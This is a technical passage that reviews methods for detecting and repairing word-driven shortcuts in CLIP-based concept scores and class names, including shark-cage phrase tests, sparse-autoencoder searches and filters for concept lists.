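The SigLIP rows suggest that the test would not work on those models. Lee attributes this to their training, which scores each image–text pair separately instead of ranking it against the rest of the batch. But SigLIP classifies images well, which would be hard to explain if it scored a wrong object above the right one about half the time. Faulty text preparation could produce the same pattern, although Lee used each model's official preprocessing. Before testing a concept on SigLIP, researchers can check that a photograph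 of a dog scores higher for "a dog" than for "a cat".

Most of Lee's harmless changes left the important words unchanged, so 0.01 is probably too low an estimate of the noise when a content word changes. In *PRSM*, Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of images of people with reworded queries and counted how many of CLIP's top 100 results stayed the same. Changing "an image of" to "a picture of" kept 89% of them. Replacing one descriptive word with a synonym kept 70% to 74%, and replacing two kept 63%. Part of that loss is legitimate because, as Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge, synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. They also report almost no correlation between the full rankings, which is hard to reconcile with an 89% overlap at the top, so the results warrant some caution.

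The replacement should be as long as the original and use equally common words. Castro and colleagues found that CLIP gives higher scores to more frequent words, and that six-word texts often score as high on a wrong picture as three-word texts do on the right one. "An underwater cage" and "an anti-predator enclosure" both have three words, like "a shark cage", but the rarer words in "an anti-predator enclosure" could lower the score by themselves.

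Reordering the words, as in "a cage for sharks", is no substitute for replacing the suspected word, because reordering leaves that word in the text and word order has little effect on CLIP's output.

Existing caption datasets can show whether a model is generally misled by shared words. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and Sastry, 2024) provides two correct captions in different words and one wrong caption for each image. *VISLA Benchmark* (2024) makes the choice harder by using wrong captions that share many words with the correct ones, while the correct captions share few words with each other. Word overlap could draw models away from the correct description of where things were, but it did less harm elsewhere in the benchmark. Neither dataset can show that a particular concept phrase is free of this problem, so the phrase still needs its own test.

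### Comparing with other phrases and classes

Raw CLIP similarities are hard to interpret because they lie in a narrow range. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports that most similarities in four datasets of images with captions were between 0.20 and 0.40, clustered around 0.30. If real captions score about 0.30 on their own images, a rule such as "above 0.25 means visible" would count many absent things as visible.

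One remedy is to rank the phrase against ordinary words. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) ranks captions of faces against the 10,000 most frequent English words. A caption at 75% fits the faces better than three quarters of those words do. The same method would give the phrase one rank for sharks without a cage and another for sharks with one. If both ranks were high and close together, the phrase would fit sharks well, but a high score would be weak evidence of a cage.

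Small differences can still decide a classification. CLIP multiplies its similarities by about 100 before the softmax turns them into probabilities, so a lead of $\Delta$ for one text over another multiplies the odds in its favour by

$$e^{100\Delta} .$$

A lead of 0.03 makes the first text about 20 times as probable as the second. The average effect of harmless rewording on CLIP ViT-B/16 is 0.008, and even that more than doubles the odds.

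The test also needs to run both phrases on photographs of rival classes, such as rays, sea turtles and other sharks, with no cage in any of them. Suppose "a shark cage" scores an average of 0.25 on sharks and 0.16 on rays, while "an underwater cage" averages 0.17 on both. The first phrase then separates sharks from rays even when no cage is present, so it can help the classifier reach the right answer, but the explanation misstates why.

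Whether the word decided a particular prediction also depends on the concept's weight for each class. If "shark" raises the image-side score by 0.09, and the concept's weight is 0.30 for "tiger shark" and 0.20 for "hammerhead", the word adds 0.009 to the tiger shark's lead. The word decides the prediction if the total lead is 0.005, but not if it is 0.05.

### Changing the photograph

Two real photographs of sharks, one with a cage and one without, will also differ in other ways. The one with the cage may show a diver or have been taken from a boat in clearer water. Editing a cage into or out of a single photograph avoids most of these differences, but the edit can leave traces that affect the score. A control edit of about the same size, such as adding a rock, helps estimate that effect. If adding the rock also raises the score for "a shark cage" by 0.03, then the 0.03 rise from adding the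 cage is not evidence that the classifier recognizes the cage.

An edit that adds a cage to the picture should keep the shark the same size, because shrinking the shark could change the scores by itself. In *Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes, including the great white shark, in front of 20 backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16 classified 52.2% of these images correctly, but only 25.0% when they made the object smaller by extending the scene around it. For example, it recognised an elephant on a railway track at the original size but labelled the smaller version a freight car. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the artificial surroundings rather than the object's size.

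The editing program seems good enough for the purpose. Forty-one people rated how well it preserved the main object, and the average rating was 4.86 out of 5. They did not rate whether the new picture looked natural as a whole.

One pair of photographs is too few. With 20 or 30 edited pairs, a researcher can average the change in each phrase's score and check whether the score nearly always moves in the same direction.

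### When the class matters more than the part

In the largest test of this kind, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) kept the text fixed and compared three groups of real photographs for each concept (*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*). For "tail", the groups were tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas. They chose nine or ten combinations from each of three datasets, including MonumAI, which contains photographs of monuments, and drew ten random samples for each combination. The scores are similarities multiplied by 100.

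| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |

On ImageNet, belonging to the right class raised an image's score by 4.4 points, and showing the part raised it by another 0.2. The failure rate is how often the images without the part scored higher than those with it, so guessing would give 50%.

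These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the photographs without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to score higher. In the CUB row, an object detector decided which birds showed the part, and many of the supposed absences may be its mistakes. For example, one concept is "brown or grayish body" for the whip-poor-will, but recognisable photographs that don't show the bird's body must be rare.

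The table also doesn't show that words are the cause. "Tail" and "tiger cat" have no word in common, and the score may be high because cats usually have tails. Concept scores can behave like this even without CLIP. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined models built on ResNet50, an ordinary image network, and found that most of the class information in their concept scores came from visual context beyond a local patch. Even with only local features, training pushed the scores towards features that distinguish the classes but that the concept labels don't support. A concept score that doesn't depend on its own feature may therefore have a visual cause, and only replacing the word can show a lexical one.

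### Separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to repair the scores with a method called CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). It works on versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Such an encoder cuts the picture into square patches, and each of its layers has several attention heads, which pass information between the patches. The similarity between image $I$ and text $T$ is then almost a sum of small contributions,

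$$S(I,T) = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{l,h,i}(T) + \epsilon ,$$

where $A_{l,h,i}(T)$ comes from layer $l$, head $h$ and patch $i$, and $\epsilon$ collects what the heads do not account for. CHILI splits the sum in three steps:

1. Smooth each head's map of contributions, to remove isolated bright patches that have little to do with what is at that spot.
2. Compare the maps with hand-drawn or detected outlines of known concepts, and give each head a weight between 0 and 1 according to how well its maps overlap with them.
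3. Multiply each smoothed map by its head's weight to get the object part, and count the rest as context.

The object part then replaces the full similarity as the concept score. To test this, Kazmierczak and colleagues measured the chance that an image containing the concept scores above an image of the same class without it. This chance rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. These results are better but still poor, since guessing would give 0.5. Using the new concept scores in a concept bottleneck model lowered its accuracy by less than one point on each dataset.

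CHILI may also fail to remove the effect of a shared word. A head has the same weight for every phrase, so a head that is good at locating sharks keeps a high weight when the phrase is "a shark cage". If the shark's patches match the word "shark" in that phrase, their contribution can count as part of the object. The four-cell test on CHILI's object scores would show whether this happens, but Kazmierczak and colleagues did not vary the wording of their concepts.

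### Blocking groups of patches

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), the method that Agarwal and colleagues present, finds which regions of a picture support a given text. It groups the patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings, so that one cluster might cover the shark and another the water. It then prevents the encoder from using one cluster at a time and measures the fall in similarity. If the original similarity is $s$ and the similarity without cluster $k$ is $s_k$, the importance of the cluster is

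$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)} ,$$

and a heat map colours each cluster by its importance.

Agarwal and colleagues apply this method to class names, but it can also test a suspected concept. For a picture of a caged shark and the phrase "a shark cage", one would compare the falls from blocking the bars and from blocking the shark. If these were 0.01 and 0.08 respectively (invented figures), the phrase's match would depend mainly on the shark. The raw falls are more informative than the heat map here because the formula makes the importances add up to 1 even when every fall is tiny. A phrase that hardly matches the picture can therefore still produce a vivid map.

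To check CCI, the researchers gradually replaced the pixels it ranked highest with random noise and tracked CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the next-best method, Grad-ECLIP. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster, so CCI was better at finding the regions CLIP needed. In a separate study, people preferred CCI's maps to those of three other methods in 91.2% of comparisons, which shows that the maps look sensible but doesn't establish that they are right.

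Blocking patches inside the encoder avoids the grey boxes and blurred areas of older methods, which can affect the score. But CLIP never trained with part of the picture blocked, so the result may still differ from what a natural photograph without the cage would give. It is also unclear how complete the blocking is. *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking in every layer, but its supplement says it happens only in the last block. By then the other patches already contain information about the cage, and hiding the cage's own patches would not remove it.

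CCI also sorts errors by whether the map falls on the foreground or the background. By this measure, the background caused only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet. But the foreground outlines include every prominent object, so an error caused by a bucket next to the animal counts as a foreground error. A cage around a shark would probably count as foreground too, so the foreground label wouldn't show whether the cage or the shark caused the error.

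Even an accurate heat map may not show whether the model responded to the part named in the text. For "a shark fin", one would expect the map to cover the shark whether the model responded to the fin or only to the shark. The region check by Ozdemir and colleagues has the same gap, since it used one bird species and an outline of the whole bird. Blocking the fin alone would help, but with only seven clusters, the fin may share a cluster with the rest of the body. Editing the fin out of the photograph and comparing "a shark fin" with "a dorsal fin" tests the named part directly.

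## Searching a whole model for unexpected word associations

Somebody has to suspect the phrase "a shark cage" before they can test it by comparing it with "an underwater cage". ImageNet has 1,000 class names and a concept list can hold thousands of phrases, so nobody can test every pair by hand. A search first finds whatever has an unusually large influence on a class. A person then looks at the examples and decides whether a word, a background or something else is responsible.

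Dreyer and colleagues ran a search of this kind on CLIP. They broke its image embedding into small components and looked for those that mattered more to a class name than they should. They sorted the failure cases they found into ambiguous words, compound nouns, printed text and visual correlations.

### Splitting the embedding into components

Alongside the image patches, CLIP's vision transformer processes an extra entry called the class token. Its final state, after a rescaling and a projection, becomes the image embedding. That state is a list of hundreds of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few components, many of which a person can interpret. For the class token $h(x)$ of an image $x$, the sum is

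$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{30{,}000} a_j(x)\, d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the fixed direction of component $j$, $a_j(x)$ is its activation (how strongly it is present in this image) and $b$ is a constant. Dreyer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on ImageNet's training images. It keeps only the 64 largest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers judge what a component responds to by looking at the images that activate it most, which ideally share a subject such as feathers or construction sites. In CLIP ViT-L/14, 17,455 components were active on at least 20 images, and an automatic labeller gave them 5,363 different labels. Principal component analysis, an older way of splitting the embedding, produced fewer than 500 labels. But for most of the components, the top images had little visibly in common, so a large part of the embedding remains hard to interpret.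 Components that were activated more strongly tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.75), which helps a search for large effects.

### Measuring what a component adds to a score

A component can be active without raising the score for a particular name. Dreyer and colleagues therefore estimate how far the similarity $y$ between the image and the text would fall if they switched component $j$ off:

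$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} .$$

The derivative is the rate at which the similarity changes with the activation. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the similarity would change if the activation were reduced to zero, assuming that rate stays constant. This approximation gives the relevance $R_j$ of every component in one pass through the network, while the exact answer would take a separate calculation for each.

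For CLIP, the result has a fairly simple form. Let $v$ and $t$ be the image and text embeddings and $\tilde d_j$ the direction of component $j$ after the same final rescaling and projection, all with length 1. Then, ignoring one small constant in the rescaling,

$$R_j \approx c_j \, a_j \left( \tilde d_j \cdot t \; - \; y \, (\tilde d_j \cdot v) \right) ,$$

where $c_j$ is a positive scaling factor. Adding more of a component turns the image embedding towards it, and this helps only if the component matches the text well enough to make up for what the turn costs. Take an image with $y = 0.25$. A component with a similarity of 0.20 to the text and 0.40 to the image gets $0.20 - 0.10 = 0.10$ in the brackets and raises the score. One with 0.05 and 0.60 gets $0.05 - 0.15 = -0.10$ and lowers it, even though it is more prominent in the image. (The numbers are invented, but Dreyer and colleagues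 did find that a highly active component may contribute nothing to the score or even work against it.)

They checked the estimates by removing up to ten components from each image, starting with the most relevant. Over these steps, the similarity averaged about 0.17, compared with about 0.25 when they removed active components at random. The relevance estimates are therefore a good guide to which components a score depends on, but not to what those components mean.

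### Flagging components that are unusual for a class

The search itself ran on CLIP ViT-B/16, using a fifth of ImageNet's training images:

1. For each class, compute the relevance of every component to the class name on about 200 images of that class, and record the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$.
2. Among the images of other classes, keep those that score high for the name (above the class's own mean score minus 1.5 standard deviations).
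3. On these images, measure how unusual each component's relevance is:

$$z_j = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} .$$

4. Flag components with $z_j$ above 3 and at least ten non-zero activations, and look at the images that activate them.

A photograph of a construction machine that scores high for "crane" would fail at the third step, because components for steel and cables contribute to its score and contribute almost nothing in photographs of the bird. After the manual review, Dreyer and colleagues counted the following cases:

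| Kind of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Names with more than one meaning, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Compound names, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words printed in the image | 21 |
| Visual correlations | 57 |

Two thirds of the cases involve the wording of the class name. It would be a mistake to conclude that wording causes more errors than backgrounds do, because the threshold favours wording. Suppose a component adds the same amount $r$ whenever it is active, and it is active in a share $p$ of the class's own images. Its mean relevance there is $pr$ and its standard deviation is $r\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so on an image of another class

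$$z_j = \frac{r - pr}{r\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} ,$$

which is above 3 only when $p$ is below 0.1. Steel cables hardly ever appear in photographs of wading birds, so the search flags them easily. But if a third of the photographs of fire trucks also show firemen, a component for firemen gets a $z_j$ of only 1.4 and escapes, although it may well cause errors. Real activations vary in strength, so the cut-off is less sharp than this, but the method should be much better at finding second meanings than at finding common backgrounds.

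The search might miss the shark cage for the same reason. One could run it with the phrase "a shark cage" in place of a class name and photographs of real cages as the reference images. Most of those photographs would probably also show a shark, so a shark component with high relevance would look normal.

The count of 57 visual correlations is also hard to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues added 50 shortcuts that earlier researchers had documented in ImageNet to their test set, but they don't make clear whether the 57 include these. If so, they found only seven through the search itself.

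### Comparing prompts, models and classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues then used the images behind the flagged cases as a test set of distractors and measured how well different methods separate them from real images of the class. Their measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two photographs of the bird score 0.30 and 0.26 for "crane" and two of the machine score 0.28 and 0.20, a bird photograph scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

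The AUROC, like the compound-noun benchmark, compares images for a single text, so a high value for "crane" would still leave ImageNet's two classes of that name tied.

The starting point for prompts was the short class name, which is the part of ImageNet's label before the first comma. Dreyer and colleagues then tried a set of three simple templates, the full label with all its synonyms, and both together. The table gives the change in AUROC against the distractors, with the standard error:

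| Kind of failure | Templates | Full label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one meaning | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound name | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Printed words | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Visual correlation | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Synonyms clearly help with ambiguous names. The gain of 0.135 may be an underestimate, because the search used the full label and so picked distractor pictures that score high despite the synonyms. But the full label can't help classes that have no synonyms, such as ImageNet's two "crane" classes.

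Any lengthening of the prompt seems to weaken the effect of words printed in the image. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the extra characters dilute the effect of a short piece of text. If a picture contains the printed class name, the bare name matches it almost letter for letter, while "an image of a" adds words that are not in the picture. The gain from templates alone is less than two standard errors, so only the gain from combining them with the full label is well supported. For visual correlations, no change to the prompt made any difference, as one would expect if the cause lies in the image.

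Larger versions of CLIP did consistently better, but the comparison favours them. The distractors are images that ViT-B/16 got wrong. A larger model may get these right but make other mistakes, which nobody searched for. The models also differ in training data, so size is not the only possible reason for the improvement.

Selection matters even more when comparing text prompts with linear classifiers, which Dreyer and colleagues trained on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet's labelled test images. The linear classifiers did better than text prompts on classes with ambiguous names but worse on visual correlations. A linear classifier never receives the name "crane", so the word's second meaning cannot mislead it. But it learns from only 50 photographs per class and will use anything they share, including a background. Text embeddings are learned from captions for all kinds of pictures, so correlations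 in one dataset affect them less.

The choice of test cases probably exaggerates both differences, though. The ambiguous cases are all failures of text prompts, because an image was included only if it scored high for the wrong name. The 50 known shortcuts came from a study of harmful features in ImageNet, the dataset used to train the linear classifiers. I expect each method to look worse on failures collected from classifiers of its own kind, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

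The same tools also reduced a purely visual shortcut, the skin-lesion classifier's reliance on a red hue. Dreyer and colleagues found the component for red and added random amounts of it to the embeddings during training, so that red no longer predicted the class. Artificially reddening the images then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

### Following the weights away from the class name

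Searching for high-scoring images of the wrong class works only if the dataset contains such images. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by examining a classifier's weights. Its method, BEE (called WASP in an earlier version), sets each class's initial weights in a linear classifier to the text embedding of the class name, so the classifier initially behaves exactly like zero-shot CLIP. Training on labelled images then changes the weights. Because the weights and phrase embeddings lie in the same space, one can compare them to find which phrases the trained weights are close to.

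BEE gets its phrases from the training images. A captioning model describes the images, a keyword program extracts short phrases, and a filter removes words that belong to any of the classes. ImageNet yields 368,170 candidates. With $w_k$ for the trained weights of class $k$ and $c$ for the embedding of a phrase, the score is

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot c \; - \; \min_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot c ,$$

so a phrase ranks high when it is much closer to class $k$ than to the class it fits least. BEE keeps the phrases at the top of the list, before the point where the scores level off.

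For ImageNet's fire truck class, one of these phrases was "firemen". To test it, Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen. When firemen were present, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of the pictures and labelled 93.4% as a fire truck, although none contained one.

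"Firemen" and "fire truck" both contain "fire", so this could be a lexical shortcut. BEE's score cannot rule that out, because it uses the final weights, which began as the embedding of the name. The product can be split into two parts:

$$w_k \cdot c = \underbrace{w_k^0 \cdot c}_{\text{class name}} + \underbrace{(w_k - w_k^0) \cdot c}_{\text{learned from images}} .$$

The first part is the class-side score. If "firemen" was already associated with "fire truck" before training, the association came from the text. Păduraru and colleagues don't report the two parts separately, though doing so would take no extra work. Even the second part may not be purely visual, because training moves the weights towards photographs of fire trucks, and CLIP may place those photographs near any phrase with "fire" in it, just as it may place photographs of sharks near "a shark cage".

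The better evidence comes from running the same pictures through ordinary image classifiers, which have never processed a class name:

| Model | Peafowl alone | Peafowl with firemen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with the trained classifier | 100% | 5.3% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 100% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 100% | 80.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100% | 55.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 100% | 98.3% |

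A shared word cannot explain why AlexNet fails. Păduraru and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that the association comes mainly from ImageNet, where firefighters often appear with fire trucks. However, the table gives only accuracy, not how often the other networks answered "fire truck". Some of their errors may come from having any people in the foreground, not just firefighters, and pictures of a peafowl with teachers would have been a useful control.

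BEE's filter also limits what it can find, because it deletes any word that appears in a class name. "A shark cage" would become "cage" before the ranking begins, so BEE can't report the most obvious lexical shortcuts. "Firemen" passes the filter because it compares whole words. "Construction site" would also pass, so BEE could still detect that the weights for a bird class such as "crane" lean towards the machine.

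BEE's clearest word association was in a classifier that reads only text, so there is no competing visual explanation. In notes on chest X-rays, BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note lowered the share of real findings that the classifier detected by 2.2%.

Another result suggests that the ranking identifies phrases that matter. Păduraru and colleagues trained classifiers on bird images in which every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. They then added a penalty that kept the weights of both classes equally close to the phrases BEE had found. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, but only to 46.6% when the penalty used random phrases from the filtered list.

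### Counting what appears in the top-ranked images

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, need neither class labels nor a trained classifier. They ask which things appear unusually often in the images that a model ranks highest for a query:

1. Caption every image in a set, such as photographs of people.
2. Have a language model list the objects and descriptions in each caption, and group entries that mean the same, such as "tv" and "television".
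3. Rank the images by their similarity to the query.
4. For each entry, subtract its share of all the images from its share of the top-ranked ones.

They repeat the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data and report a difference only if the 95% interval excludes zero. For the query "person", the model AIMv2 favoured images by 18.7 percentage points when their captions mentioned an Asian woman and by 12.3 points when they mentioned smiling. On a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 such differences had the same sign as in the first.

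A planted association gives a cleaner check. Parent and colleagues took a set of television photographs, turned half of them grey, and used CLIP to search the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 images was grey, which would happen by chance about one time in a million.

This method counts what the captions mention but doesn't examine why the model ranked an image highly. It can still expose a lexical shortcut if the query is the suspicious phrase. If a search for "a shark cage" in a mixed set of underwater photographs heavily over-represents sharks at the top but not cages, the model is matching the phrase mostly to sharks. Testing whether the word "shark" is the reason would still require changing the wording. The set also has to be mixed, because a search limited to bird photographs can't show that "crane" also matches machines. Parent and colleagues, however, usually start from images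 that all show the thing they are asking about.

Their headline figure, an average AUROC of 0.93 over six queries, is weaker evidence of unexpected associations than it seems. They took the 16 entries with the largest differences and trained a classifier to predict which images would be in the top 5% of the ranking, using the model's similarity between each image and each entry. These similarities come from the same model that produced the ranking, and nobody checked whether the entries described things visible in the images. An entry close in meaning to the query would predict the ranking very well without revealing anything unexpected. The entries for one photograph of a television, for example, included "TV". Features from competing methods did worse, but the comparison left out random words, which had preserved so much information in experiments with long concept lists.

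### When the labelling model makes the same mistake

All three searches name what they find using other models trained on similar pairs of images and text. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) uses CLIP's own text representation to describe the parts of its image encoder, so a confusion in CLIP could appear in both a part and its description.

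Dreyer and colleagues label a component with a different model, Mobile-CLIP-S2. They average its embeddings of the images that activate the component most, and compare this average $\bar v_j$ with a long list of class names:

$$\text{fit}_j(t) = \cos(\bar v_j, t) - \cos(\bar v_j, t_{\text{empty}}) ,$$

where $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The name with the best fit becomes the label. The second term is the same for every name, so it can't change which one wins, but it gives a baseline for judging whether any name fits at all.

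Dreyer and colleagues propose a second search, for components that are important to a prediction but fit the expected names badly. It found components for clip art and video-game graphics, but it is most likely to miss faults caused by ambiguous names. For example, it would pass over a component that responds to construction machines in the bird class "crane", because the name fits both the machine and the bird. The label "crane" is correct for that component, so it would also reassure a reader checking the class. The count of 76 ambiguous names doesn't have this problem, since the flagging used no labels and people looked at the images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous language may affect their labeller.

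SPELUNKA depends on its captions in a similar way. Parent and colleagues argue that a biased captioner does no harm as long as it is better than chance. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it mentions a thing that is present and $\beta$ the probability that it mentions one that is absent. If a share $p$ of the images really contains the thing, the captions will mention it in a share $\beta + (\alpha - \beta)p$ on average. Subtracting the share for all images from the share for the top-ranked ones gives

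$$\Delta_{\text{captions}} = (\alpha - \beta) \, \Delta_{\text{true}} ,$$

which has the right sign whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in both sets. They would differ if CLIP and the captioner shared a confusion. Suppose that no photograph contains a cage, but the captioner invents one in 8% of the images that CLIP ranks highest for "a shark cage" and in 1% of the whole set. The true difference is zero, but the reported difference is 7 points, above the 5-point minimum that Parent and colleagues normally use. They got similar results with three captioning models, which makes accidental errors less likely, but all three could have learned the same association between sharks and cages.

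BEE has even less protection, because it computes its class weights and its phrase embeddings with the same text encoder. This makes the generated pictures of peafowl valuable, since they test a phrase by its effect on predictions. For SPELUNKA, a person could check 100 of the top-ranked images and 100 of the others, marking whether the thing is really visible in each. Those labels would give $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each set and show whether the reported difference holds.

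## Repairing names and concept lists, and testing the repair

Once somebody has confirmed that a word causes a fault, the right repair depends on where the word acts.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Two classes have the same text, or a name suggests the wrong thing | Rename the class or add context |
| A concept only restates the class name | Delete the concept |
| A concept names a visible part but shares a word with the class | Rewrite the concept |
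| A concept counts too much for one class | Change its weight |
| A concept scores high when its feature is absent | Learn its score from image regions |

### New names for classes

A good name identifies one thing even without the rest of the list. For the bird "crane", one can add its category ("crane, a type of bird"), add a short definition, or gloss ("crane, a tall wading bird with long legs"), or replace the name ("crane bird").

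Adding a category takes the least work. Radford and colleagues needed only one template to add "a type of pet", because every class in the dataset is a pet. On ImageNet the category has to differ from class to class, but WordNet can supply it because it groups each meaning under a broader one.

Each word a gloss adds can cause a new fault. "Long legs" also fits a heron, and a gloss that mentions another class by name may match that class's photographs. The evidence for glosses is indirect. The separate descriptions that helped with the two cranes also added visual detail, so a bare definition might help less. The gain Dreyer and colleagues measured came from synonyms.

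Replacing names by hand can introduce new mistakes, such as the duplicate "sunglasses" in the list on GitHub, so anyone who edits names should repeat the search for duplicates afterwards.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks*, automated the renaming for models that outline each object in a picture and choose its name from a list of texts. Their method has four steps:

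1. Caption every training image that contains the class, and keep the ten most frequent nouns.
2. Give GPT-4 the class name with those nouns, and ask for more precise names.
3. For each object, have a trained model try to outline it from each candidate name.
4. Keep the name whose outline best overlaps the true one.

The nouns supply context that the name alone lacks. "Cradle" can mean a phone holder or a mining tool, but nouns such as "nursery" and "infant bed" led GPT-4 to suggest "baby cradle". For "fan", it could suggest "ceiling fan" or "floor fan".

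To measure the benefit, they trained the same kind of model on the MS COCO dataset with five sets of names and tested it on three datasets. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent.

| Names used in training | MS COCO | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9 | 33.1 | 58.0 |
| Edited by hand in an earlier project | 60.6 | 35.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4 synonyms without context | 47.2 | 29.7 | 45.9 |
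| GPT-4 candidates with context | 56.7 | 33.4 | 51.8 |
| Best candidate for each object | 65.5 | 38.5 | 61.3 |

Plain synonyms did much worse than the original names, so asking a language model for alternatives and using them all is a poor repair. Part of the gap may come from the test, which used a list combining the original, hand-edited and final names but left out the plain synonyms. This put the model trained on synonyms at a disadvantage.

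The gain in the last row also overstates what renaming would do for a zero-shot classifier, because Huang and colleagues retrained the model with the new names, and many of those names are more specific than the old ones. One "person", for instance, became an "engineer", which adds information without resolving any ambiguity. Five people reviewed the suggested names for the evaluation sets, a check that is still worth copying.

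As with "Vespa", the language model that writes the descriptors needs the repaired name too. When Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 about the flower "bird of paradise" in *Language in a Bottle*, they got facts about birds and had to adjust the question for the flower dataset.

### Filters for concept lists

The most widely copied filters come from Label-Free CBM, a concept bottleneck model that learns its concepts without human labels. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask GPT-3 for the features, surroundings and parent categories of each class, then remove a phrase if any of these holds:

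- It is longer than 30 characters.
- Its similarity to any class name is above 0.85.
- Its similarity to a concept already on the list is above 0.9.
- Its five best matches among the training images have an average CLIP score below a cut-off, which is between 0.25 and 0.28 depending on the dataset.
- After training, the model's score for the concept follows CLIP's score too loosely (a similarity below 0.45).

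The text similarities combine CLIP's text encoder with a general sentence encoder. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, these filters reduced 177 phrases to 142. The class-name filter removed ten, including "a car", which a search for shared words would have missed because the class is named "automobile". It also removed "truck driver" as too close to "truck", although the phrase refers to a person.

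The last two filters do not protect against lexical shortcuts, because both rely on CLIP's own scores. If shark photographs score high on "a shark cage" because of the word "shark", the phrase is more likely to pass.

Later researchers changed the class-name filter in different ways. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.9 with an encoder for chest X-rays, and Yamaguchi and colleagues make the filter optional. *CEIR* (2023) deliberately keeps concepts related to the class and tags them with its label, so that the concept scores represent the image better. That suits image representation, but it is useless to explain that a picture shows a cat because it shows "a cat".

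The cut-offs don't transfer between encoders. CLIP gives nearly all pairs of phrases fairly high similarities, so 0.85 is less strict for CLIP than for an encoder that spreads texts further apart. A sensible way to set a cut-off is to sort the phrases by similarity and read those near the proposed value.

Yang and colleagues instead use string matching to remove class names from the concepts in their model, LaBo. If a concept contains the full class name, they replace the name with its parent category. If it contains all the words of the name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for "carrot cake", they delete the concept.

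Concepts can still contain single words from a name. The top concepts for the flower "barbeton daisy" include "member of the daisy family" and "named after the city of barberton". The dataset misspells the flower's name, so even a search for each word in the name would miss "barberton". For the horned lark, LaBo kept "black horn on each side of their head". This phrase also repeats part of the name, but it is useful because it describes the bird's small dark tufts of feathers.

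*Concept Flow Models* (2026) is stricter and discards any concept that contains a class name or a substring of one. It then removes any concept whose similarity to an earlier one is above 0.9.

Language-Anchored Decomposition, a method from July 2026 for explaining an existing classifier without changing it, combines the two approaches. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, have a language model propose 25 concepts for each class and filter them in two stages:

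1. **Words.** Remove a phrase if it doesn't have two or three words, contains a filler such as "object", repeats an accepted concept or contains the class name. A phrase that partly overlaps with the class name may stay if it also contains a word from a list of visual attributes, such as "furry", "tail" or "metal".
2. **CLIP.** Rank the remaining phrases by their similarity to the average embedding of up to 100 images of the class. Go down the ranking and accept a phrase only if its similarity to every phrase already accepted is below 0.80.

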